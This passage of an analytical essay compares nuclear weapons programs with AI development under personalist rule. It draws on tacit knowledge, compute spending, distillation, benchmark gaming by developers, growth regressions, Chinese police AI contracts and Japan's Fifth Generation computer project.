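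These delays reflect both missing skill and the time each country needed to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could use the national stock of material and the documents from Los Alamos, but its first two tests, in 1953, failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore had chosen an untried design, which may explain the failures just as well as inexperience does. The first tests of foreign programs all seem to have succeeded.

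Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program but probably doesn't stop it. An Iranian example in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) is consistent with this. Iranian technicians assembled centrifuges with their bare hands, and the traces of sweat they left unbalanced the machines and destroyed them. The engineers worked out the cause by themselves, though they probably lost a few weeks.

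The idea of tacit knowledge was political from the start. Dennis traces it to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who feared that states such as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were destroying scientific freedom. Polanyi argued that tacit knowledge was too personal for a state ever to possess, so scientists had to govern themselves. Hymans makes a similar case for professional autonomy. If AI work also depends heavily on tacit knowledge, officials who override researchers will be overriding people who know things they can't fully write down.

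### The same kind of skill in AI

Partway through a large training run, the measured error may suddenly jump, or some of the thousands of chips may fail. Engineers then have to decide whether to continue, go back to a saved copy and change the settings, or abandon the run. Written procedures help, but the engineers often have to act before they know the cause. A deadline like the 45 days that Hussein Kamel gave Iraq's centrifuge team would push them to continue and hope the run recovers.

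Interpreting small experiments also takes judgment, because results from a small model may not hold for a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings larger gains as developers use more computing power. A team that judged it only by small tests would have underrated it. Weapons designers had a similar problem with their simulations, which were accurate under some conditions and misleading under others.

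*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the history of atomic spying suggests about AI, says that choosing training data may also involve tacit knowledge. It puts more weight on research "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and reports one researcher's impression that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced doctoral students, who have better taste than beginners. One researcher's impression is thin evidence, and it doesn't show whether the best AI company has noticeably better taste than the second best.

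Spending figures show how much of the work calls for this sort of judgment. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes figures from the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. It estimates the cost of the final training runs behind each company's released models and compares the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

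| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are uncertain. The final runs' share of MiniMax's research computing budget falls to about 12 percent if its video models are excluded. The estimates also measure spending, not calculations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Even so, all three companies spent more than three-quarters of their research computing budgets on work other than final runs. In the American nuclear program, by contrast, only 10 to 30 percent of tests served mainly to improve understanding of the physics.

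Most individual experiments use little computing. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) counted the runs behind Moshi, a speech model, excluding those for its underlying language model. Runs that used less than one day of a single chip's time made up 42 percent of the total but a negligible share of the computing. An official who wanted to approve every experiment would have to rule on many small technical questions, and would probably do more harm by delaying the experiments than by making the wrong decision on any one of them.

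### Chips, rented computers and a market for researchers

Most of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first nuclear bombs, went into producing fissile material. Later nuclear programs also had to produce it, usually in secret and with limited help. AI developers depend on advanced chips, which are similarly hard to make, but other companies already make and sell them. A state with money can therefore skip the hardest industrial step by buying chips.

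AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can reliably withhold. Chips come closest, because Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved many advanced chips into China despite export controls, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. The article also expects Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually.

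This difference shrinks as trade restrictions tighten. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that if states restrict the chip trade further, success in AI could again depend on solving hard problems in materials and manufacturing. A government that has to build its own chip industry takes on long, specialized work that can fail at many points, and the nuclear lesson applies best to that kind of work.

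A developer doesn't have to own the machines, either. MiniMax used only cloud services for its research computing. SpaceX rents data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply of AI computing at the end of 2025, and OpenAI only 10 to 15 percent.

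A government that rents computers for AI loses less when it manages a project badly. Choosing the wrong method for a uranium plant wastes years of construction, but if an AI team fails, the government can give the same computers to another team the next day. It can also pay the cloud company's engineers to keep the machines running, so it needs fewer skilled people of its own. But a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, can end the arrangement.

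Mismanagement does more damage to a project when its researchers are free to leave for other employers. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, points out that the scientists of the Manhattan Project and its Soviet counterpart worked in isolation imposed by the state. AI researchers can compare job offers, and Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. A researcher whose minister keeps overruling him would therefore have good alternatives, unless an exit ban kept him in the country.

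A government can use the same market to hire experts from abroad. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad for training and brought them home. Hiring foreigners could make up for weak universities, but foreigners can also quit more easily when officials mistreat them.

### How quickly rivals copy a result

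An AI model is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union stole a bomb design but had to create an entire nuclear industry before it could use the design. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains the file and enough computers can run the model without any of the skill that went into making it. Developers of open-weight models give this file away.

Competitors can also rebuild a result from limited public information. Google's DeepMind laboratory released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that works through a problem at length before answering. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that an open-weight model from DeepSeek matched o1-preview on several of them about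 4.3 months later.

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected tacit knowledge to be about as hard to re-create as to create, and every later bomb program they could date took longer than the Manhattan Project. Some AI teams have caught up quickly, so tacit knowledge seems to protect a lead in AI much less than it did in nuclear weapons. But those teams already had experienced researchers who worked with similar tools and read the same papers. MacKenzie argues that people can fill the gaps in written instructions only if they come from a similar technical culture. A new ministry laboratory with few experienced researchers might take much longer to catch up.

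Followers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that these may have amounted to 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model. Nuclear programs had nothing comparable, because a country cannot learn to build a bomb by querying a finished one.

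The smaller the student model, the less of the original's ability it keeps. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a hard mathematics test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold but probably not tenfold, and many Chinese companies faced about a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. Leading companies could also prevent others from distilling their best models by keeping them in-house or offering them only to selected customers.

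On balance, copying makes the nuclear lesson much weaker for a state that is content to follow. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* put the historical lag of open models at six to eighteen months and described as remarkable their developers' ability to keep it stable on far smaller budgets. The three-month gap in December 2026 is even shorter.

### How fast errors come to light

Frequent tests limit the damage that a bad decision can do. A project that finds out only every five years whether its approach works can correct itself twice in a decade, while one that finds out every three months can do so forty times. If each correction removes a tenth of the remaining error, 81 percent of the original error is left after two corrections (0.9²) and about 1.5 percent after forty (0.9⁴⁰).

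This assumes that staff report every result honestly and that managers act on it. The picture changes if fear or politics blocks nine out of ten corrections:

| Feedback | Error left if all corrections happen | Error left if one in ten happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 81% | 98% |
| Every three months | 1.5% | 66% |

With these invented numbers, a frightened project with fast feedback still does better than an honest project with slow feedback. However, it falls much further behind an honest rival with the same fast feedback. So quick experiments make outright failure less likely, but they can make interference more damaging in a race, because competitors learn from the results that the frightened project ignores.

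Nuclear and AI projects differ less in how quickly they can test ideas than a comparison of five years with three months suggests. Los Alamos studied implosion with substitute cores long before it had enough plutonium for a bomb, and Livermore's two failed tests were only eleven days apart. In AI, a small experiment may take hours, but a full-scale training run can take months, and some mistakes show up only at full scale. A project can also run experiments constantly and learn little if its leader has already decided which method must win.

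Public benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can use to compare models, provide a check that a secret bomb program lacks. Juan Perón had no simple way to test Ronald Richter's claim of controlled fusion before announcing it. A president whose officials promise a world-class model can ask an outside testing firm to compare it with its rivals. This helps only if the president wants to know the result and the officials give the firm access to the model.

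Developers can also game benchmarks by training on the test questions or on very similar tasks. *How far behind are open models* found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. It attributes this difference to developers of open models failing to filter out test data, training for the tests, or both. Technical faults at the companies that host open models could explain part of the difference, and some of the private tests were not fully private. Still, the larger gap on private tests is what one would expect if public scores make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are.

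Benchmarks are therefore good at exposing a model that doesn't work, but worse at distinguishing a strong model from one that its makers tuned to the benchmark. Officials who receive bonuses for high scores have an incentive to tune models this way. The finding that rulers are easily deceived about nuclear programs therefore applies less strongly to AI, but it still applies, especially to systems that nobody outside the government can test.

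### A goal that moves

A state that tests its first bomb twenty years after its rivals still becomes a nuclear power. AI Frontiers argues that even an old and simple nuclear weapon changes a country's position in world politics, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. AI development also has no unmistakable moment of success like a bomb test. British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles, and the Modern War Institute doubts that anything similar would reveal an AI breakthrough.

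Copying works well when the goal is fixed, as it was for the Soviet bomb project. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project's leaders had reason to believe that they would be executed if their first test failed. They already had their own design but copied the American one because it was safer, which served Stalin's purposes very well. Fear may similarly push AI researchers toward methods that a foreign company has already proved, since they wouldn't be punished for repeating a success. Their project would then keep producing decent models but never reach the frontier.

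Copying also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. Followers have also had to run experiments of their own, as the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai show. Epoch AI notes that many of the most notable advances, including the transformer and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have far more computing power than most. It also credits DeepSeek with real inventions, so followers can innovate, but matching a leader's old score isn't evidence of innovation.

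How far the nuclear lesson applies thus depends on what a state wants from AI. A state can buy or copy most of what it needs if it only wants useful tools, but to lead, it has to discover things that nobody has published, and this depends on its researchers' judgment.

### Pressures toward a bomb-like program

AI Frontiers argues that the nuclear comparison is fundamentally mistaken, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology that has many commercial uses and that many people can build. Its argument concerns arms control, but it also implies that AI is easier to organize than a bomb program. Private customers pay for much of the work, competing companies try different approaches, and a government can use the results without directing the research.

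Some trends point toward AI needing the kind of organization that nuclear weapons needed. Epoch AI describes American data center construction as larger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks. Scale alone doesn't require that kind of organization, since a company can spend billions on machines it knows how to use. The more important trend is that failed training runs become more expensive as runs grow, which gives developers a reason to take fewer risks at full scale. Each large decision, and the person who makes it, then matters more.

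Security could have a bigger effect. If governments come to treat frontier models as military secrets, companies may publish less, restrict access to their models and limit whom they hire. Each would make copying harder and outside checks rarer. Secrecy would also make it easier for a project to hide its failures from its own government. A country that closed its research to protect a lead might recreate some of the conditions that Hymans blames for slow bomb programs.

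Followers may also be unable to learn in some of the ways that leaders can. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A rival that copied a model's answers would still lack the reactions of millions of customers. A state laboratory that served only a few ministries would have the same disadvantage, even if its managers treated the staff well.

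The automation of AI research is the hardest trend to judge. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought AI was speeding up AI research noticeably but not yet dramatically, and it expected larger effects within a few years. Epoch also thought automation could widen the leading companies' lead, because they can run more copies of the best models. Early success would then matter more, and rivals would gain less by imitating the leaders.

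Automation could also replace some of the people whose judgment a ruler would otherwise need. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA that only exceptionally skilled technicians could at first make work. Manufacturers later built the skill into machines that laboratories can now buy. If a government can buy or download an AI system that can choose experiments and rescue failing training runs, scientists who resign or hide bad news will do less damage to the project. The ruler would still have to accept the system's results when they contradicted him. He would also depend on the system's supplier unless he could run it himself.

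## Statistical studies of personal rule, growth and innovation

Hymans studied seventeen nuclear projects, too few to separate the effect of personal rule from other differences between countries such as Iraq and France. Economists who study growth have thousands of annual observations from most of the world's countries, so they can ask whether personal rule does harm on average.

### Comparing countries with themselves

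The simplest approach is to compare average growth rates. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) report in *The Personalist Penalty* that between 1961 and 2010 democracies grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year. Institutionalized autocracies, where a party, army or legislature limits the ruler, grew by 2.31 percent, and personalist autocracies by 1.37 percent. Growing one percentage point faster each year for fifty years makes a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise have been.

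Such averages can mislead, because personalist rulers may simply be more common in countries that would have grown slowly anyway. Blattman and colleagues therefore use a dynamic panel. A panel follows many countries year after year, in this case up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010. It is dynamic because the model uses each country's recent income to help predict its present income. In words, the equation is:

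income per person = *a* × autocracy + *p* × personalist autocracy + income in each of the last four years + country effect + year effect + error

Income is in logarithms, so *a* and *p* can be read roughly as percentages. The first variable is 1 for every autocracy, and the second is 1 only for personalist autocracies. So *a* is the gap between institutionalized autocracies and democracies, and *p* is the gap between personalist and institutionalized autocracies.

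The country effect absorbs a country's permanent features, such as its geography, so the model compares Zaire with itself at other times rather than with Norway. The year effect absorbs shocks that hit every country, such as a jump in the oil price. The model includes past income because governments often fall during recessions. If a general seizes power in a slump that then continues, a simple before-and-after comparison would make him look responsible for it. The dynamic panel instead compares the country's performance with what its recent path would have predicted.

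We can read *p* as the effect of personal rule only if we assume that nothing else both brings such rulers to power and lowers income afterwards. A looming civil war could do both without showing up in past income. Blattman and colleagues advise caution about causal claims from such models.

### The personalist penalty

Political scientists have no agreed measure of personal rule, so Blattman and colleagues tried six. The table gives the estimated first-year difference in income between personalist and institutionalized autocracies.

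| What the measure captures | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's hold on offices and freedom from party and army | −1.0 to −1.1% | yes |
| Branches of government that can block a policy | −0.9% | yes |
| Overall type of regime | −0.6% | no |
| Ruler's ties to the party, army and security forces | +0.1% | no |
| Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.1% | no |
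| Legal checks on the executive | +0.2% | no |

Personalist regimes show a clear growth penalty on only two of the six measures, and institutionalized autocracies do not differ significantly from democracies on any of them. Blattman and colleagues therefore conclude that if autocracy slows growth at all, it does so in personalist regimes.

Some of the disagreement comes from the income data. With other published income series, the penalty for personalist rule is larger and usually significant when personalism is measured by the overall type of regime. But in three of those series, personalist autocracies do significantly better than institutionalized ones when the measure is legal checks.

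The larger problem is that the six measures pick out different countries. Correlations between them range from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are around 0.2. At 0.2, one measure accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in another. Measures of autocracy, by comparison, correlate at 0.73 or more. Researchers therefore agree fairly well about which countries are autocracies but hardly at all about which autocracies are personalist. Even Mao's China counts as personalist on some measures and institutionalized on others. Gehlbach says in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the research that scholars can now measure the dangers of personal rule, but this seems optimistic given how weakly the measures correlate.

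The evidence may be muddled partly because personal rule does harm only in extreme cases. Two of the six measures above split autocracies at the median. Suppose personal rule lowers income by 3 percent in the most personalist tenth of autocracies and has no effect in the rest. A study that compared the more personalist half with the other half would find an average loss of 0.6 percent (3 × 10/50) and could easily miss the effect.

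If the harm did work this way, a leader could increase his personal control for years with little economic harm until he passed some extreme point. A forecaster would then need to know whether a country had passed that point, and the measures agree too little to determine this.

The broad pattern does appear in much longer records. Knutsen (2018) used data on more than 180 political units going back to 1789 and found that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes. He also found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, so an average for personalist regimes is a poor guide to any particular one.

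### From growth to frontier research

Two of Blattman and colleagues' explanations for a penalty closely resemble Hymans's account of nuclear projects. In both accounts, frightened subordinates tell the ruler what he wants to hear, and the ruler prefers loyal people to competent ones. But these explanations come from earlier theory, and the regressions do not test them directly. Blattman and colleagues studied outcomes that governments record, such as investment, schooling and unrest.

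When personal rule was measured by the ruler's hold on offices, personalist autocracies had less private investment than institutionalized ones, but no less public investment. They also had more riots, and their total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of capital and labor) was about 1.3 percent lower. When personal rule was measured by the number of branches that can block a policy, personalist autocracies again had lower productivity, as well as lower school enrollment, higher child mortality and more civil war.

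The productivity result is the most relevant to AI projects. It fits a state that keeps spending but gets less for its money, as Libya did with its centrifuges. However, national productivity covers farms, mines and shops as well as laboratories, and riots alone could reduce it. A ruler can also protect a favored laboratory from the shortages that affect everyone else. Low private investment would do more harm where companies build the models than where a ministry does.

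The large sample also doesn't help much here, because most of the personalist regimes in it never had the money or engineers to attempt anything like frontier AI. An average dominated by poorer countries is weak evidence about the few autocracies that have both, and there are too few of those for a separate regression.

### How researchers classify China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz sort autocracies by who holds power. The V-Dem Institute, which rates democracy around the world, sorts them by whether they hold multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair, while a closed autocracy holds none for its national leadership.

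| Country | Who holds power (data to 2010) | Elections (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| China | dominant party | closed autocracy |
| Russia | personalist | electoral autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | monarchy | closed autocracy |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | monarchy | closed autocracy |

According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's 2026 report counted Russia among 57 electoral autocracies and classed another 35 countries as closed autocracies. Blattman and colleagues think Russia is more personalist than China, noting that Russia's autocracy since communism has never been as institutionalized as China's. Using the elections column as a measure of personal rule would lead to the opposite conclusion.

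The monarchies fit badly into either scheme. When Blattman and colleagues use the classification by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, they count every autocracy not labeled personalist as institutionalized. This puts Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the same group as Mexico under its ruling party, although a king may face fewer constraints than a Mexican president did. The growth results on that measure therefore provide little evidence about the Gulf.

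The regime data in the growth study stop between 2008 and 2010, before Xi Jinping became China's party leader in 2012. The study therefore covers China after Mao mostly under collective party leadership, and the country can no longer safely be described that way. V-Dem also has an index of how far a government portrays its leader as having extraordinary personal qualities. Jadeja (2022), in *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping*, shows that China's score was very high under Mao, fell substantially after him, and approached his level again in 2017. In early 2018, China removed the two-term limit on the presidency.

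Propaganda about a leader is different from power over the party, though. Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China’s strongman?* used an eight-part index by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, most of which concerns how a leader and his supporters divide power, and answered "not quite." Blattman and colleagues are less hesitant, naming Xi and Vladimir Putin as rulers who have systematically removed checks on their power. These sources agree that China has moved toward personal rule but not on how far, which is the important question if only extreme personal rule does harm.

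### Police contracts and facial recognition

National income measures technical work only indirectly, so data on AI companies are valuable. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether an autocracy's fear of protest could drive innovation in AI. They combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China with nearly three million government contracts and the software releases of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

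Beraja and colleagues first compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A growing city might have had both more protests and more money for software, so they also used the weather. Storms and rain influence whether a protest happens but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. For unrest traceable to local weather, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

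The purchases seem to have helped limit unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter.

Beraja and colleagues then followed companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers. The companies had not been pulling ahead before they won the contracts. They also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with contracts from other agencies, such as hospitals and schools. That is a large effect because very few of these companies exported anything.

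Police data may explain much of the gain. One 2018 contract with a city police department called for a system covering at least 30 million people, and a company can use what it learns from such data in products for shops or banks. The money from contracts may also contribute. In one version of the comparison with other government contracts, adjusting for the size of the company and the contract reduces the extra output from about ten products to four, and the result is no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues consider a similar adjustment elsewhere too strict, because a contract's value is part of how it helps the company.

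The findings don't conflict with Hymans. The police chose a goal and paid for it, and nothing in the data suggests they told engineers how to design an algorithm. Hymans expects political leaders to help a project when they behave this way. The study compares Chinese companies only with one another, so it can't show that they would have done worse in a democracy.

### Why surveillance may not help language models

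Facial recognition improves with large collections of face images and video, which police forces have and private companies usually lack. Police footage adds little to frontier language models, which depend on text, code and reinforcement learning.

Police departments also know what they want from facial recognition and can tell whether it works. A company trying to advance the frontier must choose experiments without a customer who can describe the result. Beraja and colleagues counted product releases, which they acknowledge are generally small inventions within a known technology. These counts can rise quickly even in a country that never produces anything like the transformer.

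Surveillance work might divert engineers from more general research. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that police contracts harmed other facial-recognition companies, but they could not check for harm to other branches of AI.

Some benefits could still carry over, since security services may want language models to read messages and summarize reports, and money earned from cameras can pay for other research. But these benefits would come from having a large government customer, which democracies can provide too. Beraja and colleagues cite the American military research agency DARPA and Israel's military as supporters of innovation.

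### The case for an authoritarian advantage

The legal scholar Angela Zhang made a broader case in *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, published in The Strategist in 2024. She argued that surveillance gives companies in China and the UAE a steady market that Western companies lack, especially since the European Union banned most facial recognition in public spaces. Authoritarian governments can also give companies access to valuable data, such as the anonymized hospital records that UAE companies have used to train models. Both countries have privacy and copyright laws but enforce them loosely when they hinder AI development, while Western companies face strict rules and lawsuits.

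Zhang adds that these governments can direct money through state-owned companies and sovereign wealth funds. She credits this model of government with part of the UAE's early success with its Falcon language model, and she doubts that a democracy could copy it. She also notes that American chip restrictions held China back, while the UAE could still buy the chips it needed.

Her evidence on Chinese companies comes from research by the economist David Yang and his co-authors. Yang also co-wrote *AI-tocracy*, so this evidence is not independent support for that study. The advantages she lists are mostly inputs, such as data, money and permission. A ruler can supply all of them and still ruin a project by overruling its scientists. Legal obstacles have not kept American companies from building the leading models. Permission probably matters most in putting AI to use, for example in hospitals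 or policing, where an authoritarian state might move faster even with a model slightly behind the best.

### Catching up and exploring

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey offers an explanation for why authoritarian systems succeed in some cases and fail in others. He argues that centralized systems are good at exploiting existing technology but worse than decentralized ones at discovering new technology. Planners can set targets and punish laggards when everyone knows what good performance looks like. With a new technology they have no benchmark, and much of the useful knowledge is scattered among people trying different things.

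Frey's main example is the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite but failed at computers. It had talented scientists and built a counterpart to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow. But officials in Moscow directed the work there, while engineers in California moved between companies that were testing many ideas at once.

The same pattern appears in democracies. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes. Japan's closely coordinated companies then struggled as computing shifted from hardware to software. French planners did well while France adopted American methods of mass production, but they could not forecast the technologies that followed. Since Japan and France were not dictatorships, Frey's explanation depends on central control, not personal rule.

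Frey chose these cases knowing how they ended, and the Soviet economy had many other weaknesses. He also argues that greater scale won't produce breakthroughs in AI, citing large language models' scores of about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning. But models that reason at length had already scored far higher by the time he wrote. Those higher scores don't clearly refute him, because the models combined more computing power with a new training method that somebody had to discover.

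Frey's account is compatible with the results on police contracts, since facial recognition was already an established technology when Chinese companies began developing new products for it. He also argues that Chinese officials increasingly favor politically reliable companies and reward crude indicators such as the number of patents. He considers companies without strong political connections, such as DeepSeek, the most innovative. But these companies have little legal protection if the government's priorities change, so they have to put effort into building political alliances.

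Frey has a similar worry about the United States, where he sees a few large companies gaining control of AI and its supply of chips. He rejects the idea that governments should leave AI to a handful of "national champions." By his reasoning, a democracy that merged its competing laboratories into one national project would lose some of the variety that helped put it ahead, even if its leaders never threatened scientists.

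## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1993

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese government program to develop a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy, started it in 1982 and ended it in 1993. Japan was a democracy with a capable bureaucracy, so personal rule can't explain the project's problems.

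At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, the MITI official S. Okamatsu said that Japan's information technology policy had been to catch up, by developing technologies after other countries had announced them. The new project would try to create leading technology instead. His remarks appear in a report by JIPDEC (1982), the nonprofit Japan Information Processing Development Center, which did the early planning. If Frey is right that central planners are better at catching up than at exploring, the new goal suited MITI less well than the old one.

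### Choosing logic

JIPDEC set up a committee in 1979 to choose the technology. About a hundred specialists held well over a hundred meetings, according to the official account in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). They considered options including scientific supercomputers, better workstations and large databases, and decided to concentrate on machines that reason from stored knowledge. The target was a thousand-processor prototype that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

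A logical inference is one step of reasoning in a logic program. In most programming languages, the programmer writes instructions for the computer to carry out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example:

- Hana is a parent of Ken.
- Ken is a parent of Yui.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

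If someone asks who Yui's grandparent is, the computer uses the rule to split the question in two. It first looks up Yui's parent, who is Ken, and then Ken's parent, who is Hana. Applying the rule takes one inference and using the two facts takes two more, so a machine at the low end of the target could answer about 33 million such questions per second.

Several processors could check different relatives in a large family tree at the same time. The planners therefore hoped logic programming would suit both artificial intelligence and parallel computers. Kowalski's *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* also described benefits for databases and for specifying what software should do. Under the plan, engineers would design processors to run a logic language, and programmers would write all the software in it, including the operating system.

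### Money and staff

MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982 to do the research. The ministry paid the project's whole budget of about 54 billion yen, or $417 million by the conversion in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget in yen |
|---|---|---|---|
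| Initial | 1982–84 | basic technologies | 8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | small and medium-sized subsystems | 22 billion |
| Final | 1989–92 | complete prototype | 25 billion |

The ministry had to negotiate the project's funding with the Ministry of Finance every year. In 1981 Okamatsu said the first stage would need about 10 billion yen, but it received 8 billion. The final stage took four years instead of the planned three.

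Competing computer companies lent ICOT most of its researchers for limited periods. Michard (1992) reports that the institute grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including foreign visitors. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, argue that with temporary staff and a fixed deadline, ICOT could not get the most out of both its scientific and its industrial work.

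The researchers seem to have had plenty of professional autonomy. Okamatsu said he had skipped the earlier conference sessions because they were too technical for "the likes of us." ICOT's researchers chose their own programming language. They began with Prolog, an existing logic language, but found that it lacked a basic way to run many tasks at once. Kazunori Ueda then designed a language called GHC, which became the core of ICOT's own language, KL1. This was a major correction, but it kept the project within logic programming.

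### Why so few people used the results

At the 1981 conference, I. Toda, a research manager at the telephone company NTT, had warned against settling on a design too early. He said it was extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine from the outset in a field with so little experience. He advised building systems for particular uses first and letting a general design emerge from them. He also expected the early years to require a management style suited to developing many alternatives in parallel.

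ICOT tried several designs for its parallel machines, but all of them ran logic programs. *FGCS Assessment* (1992), one of the evaluations outside researchers wrote as the project was ending, praises its unity of purpose but notes that such unity can lead a team to ignore an important scientific problem close to its work because the problem falls outside the chosen approach.

The special hardware became the most obvious weakness. While ICOT was developing its processors, other companies improved ordinary microprocessors every year. They could spread the cost of each new design over many customers, which ICOT could not. Tick (1992) writes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers regarded the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure, and that Japanese companies had no experience of designing microprocessors when the project began. In *Some Thoughts on the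 FGCS Project* (Stevens, 1992), the computer scientist Rick Stevens writes that special hardware gave knowledge-based systems no speed advantage over general-purpose hardware.

The hardware also kept users away from the software, because anyone who wanted to run ICOT's large programs needed one of its special machines. A version for the common Unix operating system was good enough for learning the language but not for serious work. ICOT did not begin moving its software to ordinary computers until 1993, in a two-year follow-on project. The planners had understood the problem of compatibility from the start, since they had wanted the new machines to run existing software as well.

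At the 1981 conference, the French mathematician J.-L. Lions said that the planners had not consulted users enough. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the planning committee, acknowledged that the project seemed to have ignored applications, which he blamed on a lack of resources. Shapiro (1992), a logic-programming researcher who had followed the project from the beginning, made much the same criticism. He wrote that ICOT had built its applications in an artificial setting, when the people who needed them should have built them. He suggested giving about fifty outside groups grants to use the software. The grants would have cost roughly a tenth of the project's average annual budget.

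The computer companies showed little interest in the results either. They supplied staff and worked as subcontractors, but *Report on FGCS Project*, another outside evaluation, raises the possibility that the project's leaders had not tried hard enough to win their real support. A June 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had not produced technology the industry wanted. By then the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

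These problems all arose because the planners had tied the processors, the language and the operating system to logic programming. A company that doubted the approach could not easily use one part without the others.

### What the project delivered

ICOT produced a working prototype. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, running an operating system called PIMOS. Demonstration programs handled legal reasoning, genetic data and theorem proving. *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* puts the speed of one machine at about 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the target range, but notes that these inferences may not be quite the same as those in the original target.

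The project may have benefited Japan's computer scientists more than its computer technology. Tick, who worked at ICOT for a year, saw engineers from different companies cooperate, exchange email with researchers abroad and publish their results, all of which was unusual in Japanese corporate research. ICOT produced a high share of PhDs for a Japanese research organization, and several of its researchers became professors. Some changed employers when many Japanese workers still expected to stay with one company for life.

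The project also influenced other governments, partly by frightening them. According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the European Commission responded with its ESPRIT research program and Britain with its Alvey program. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas.

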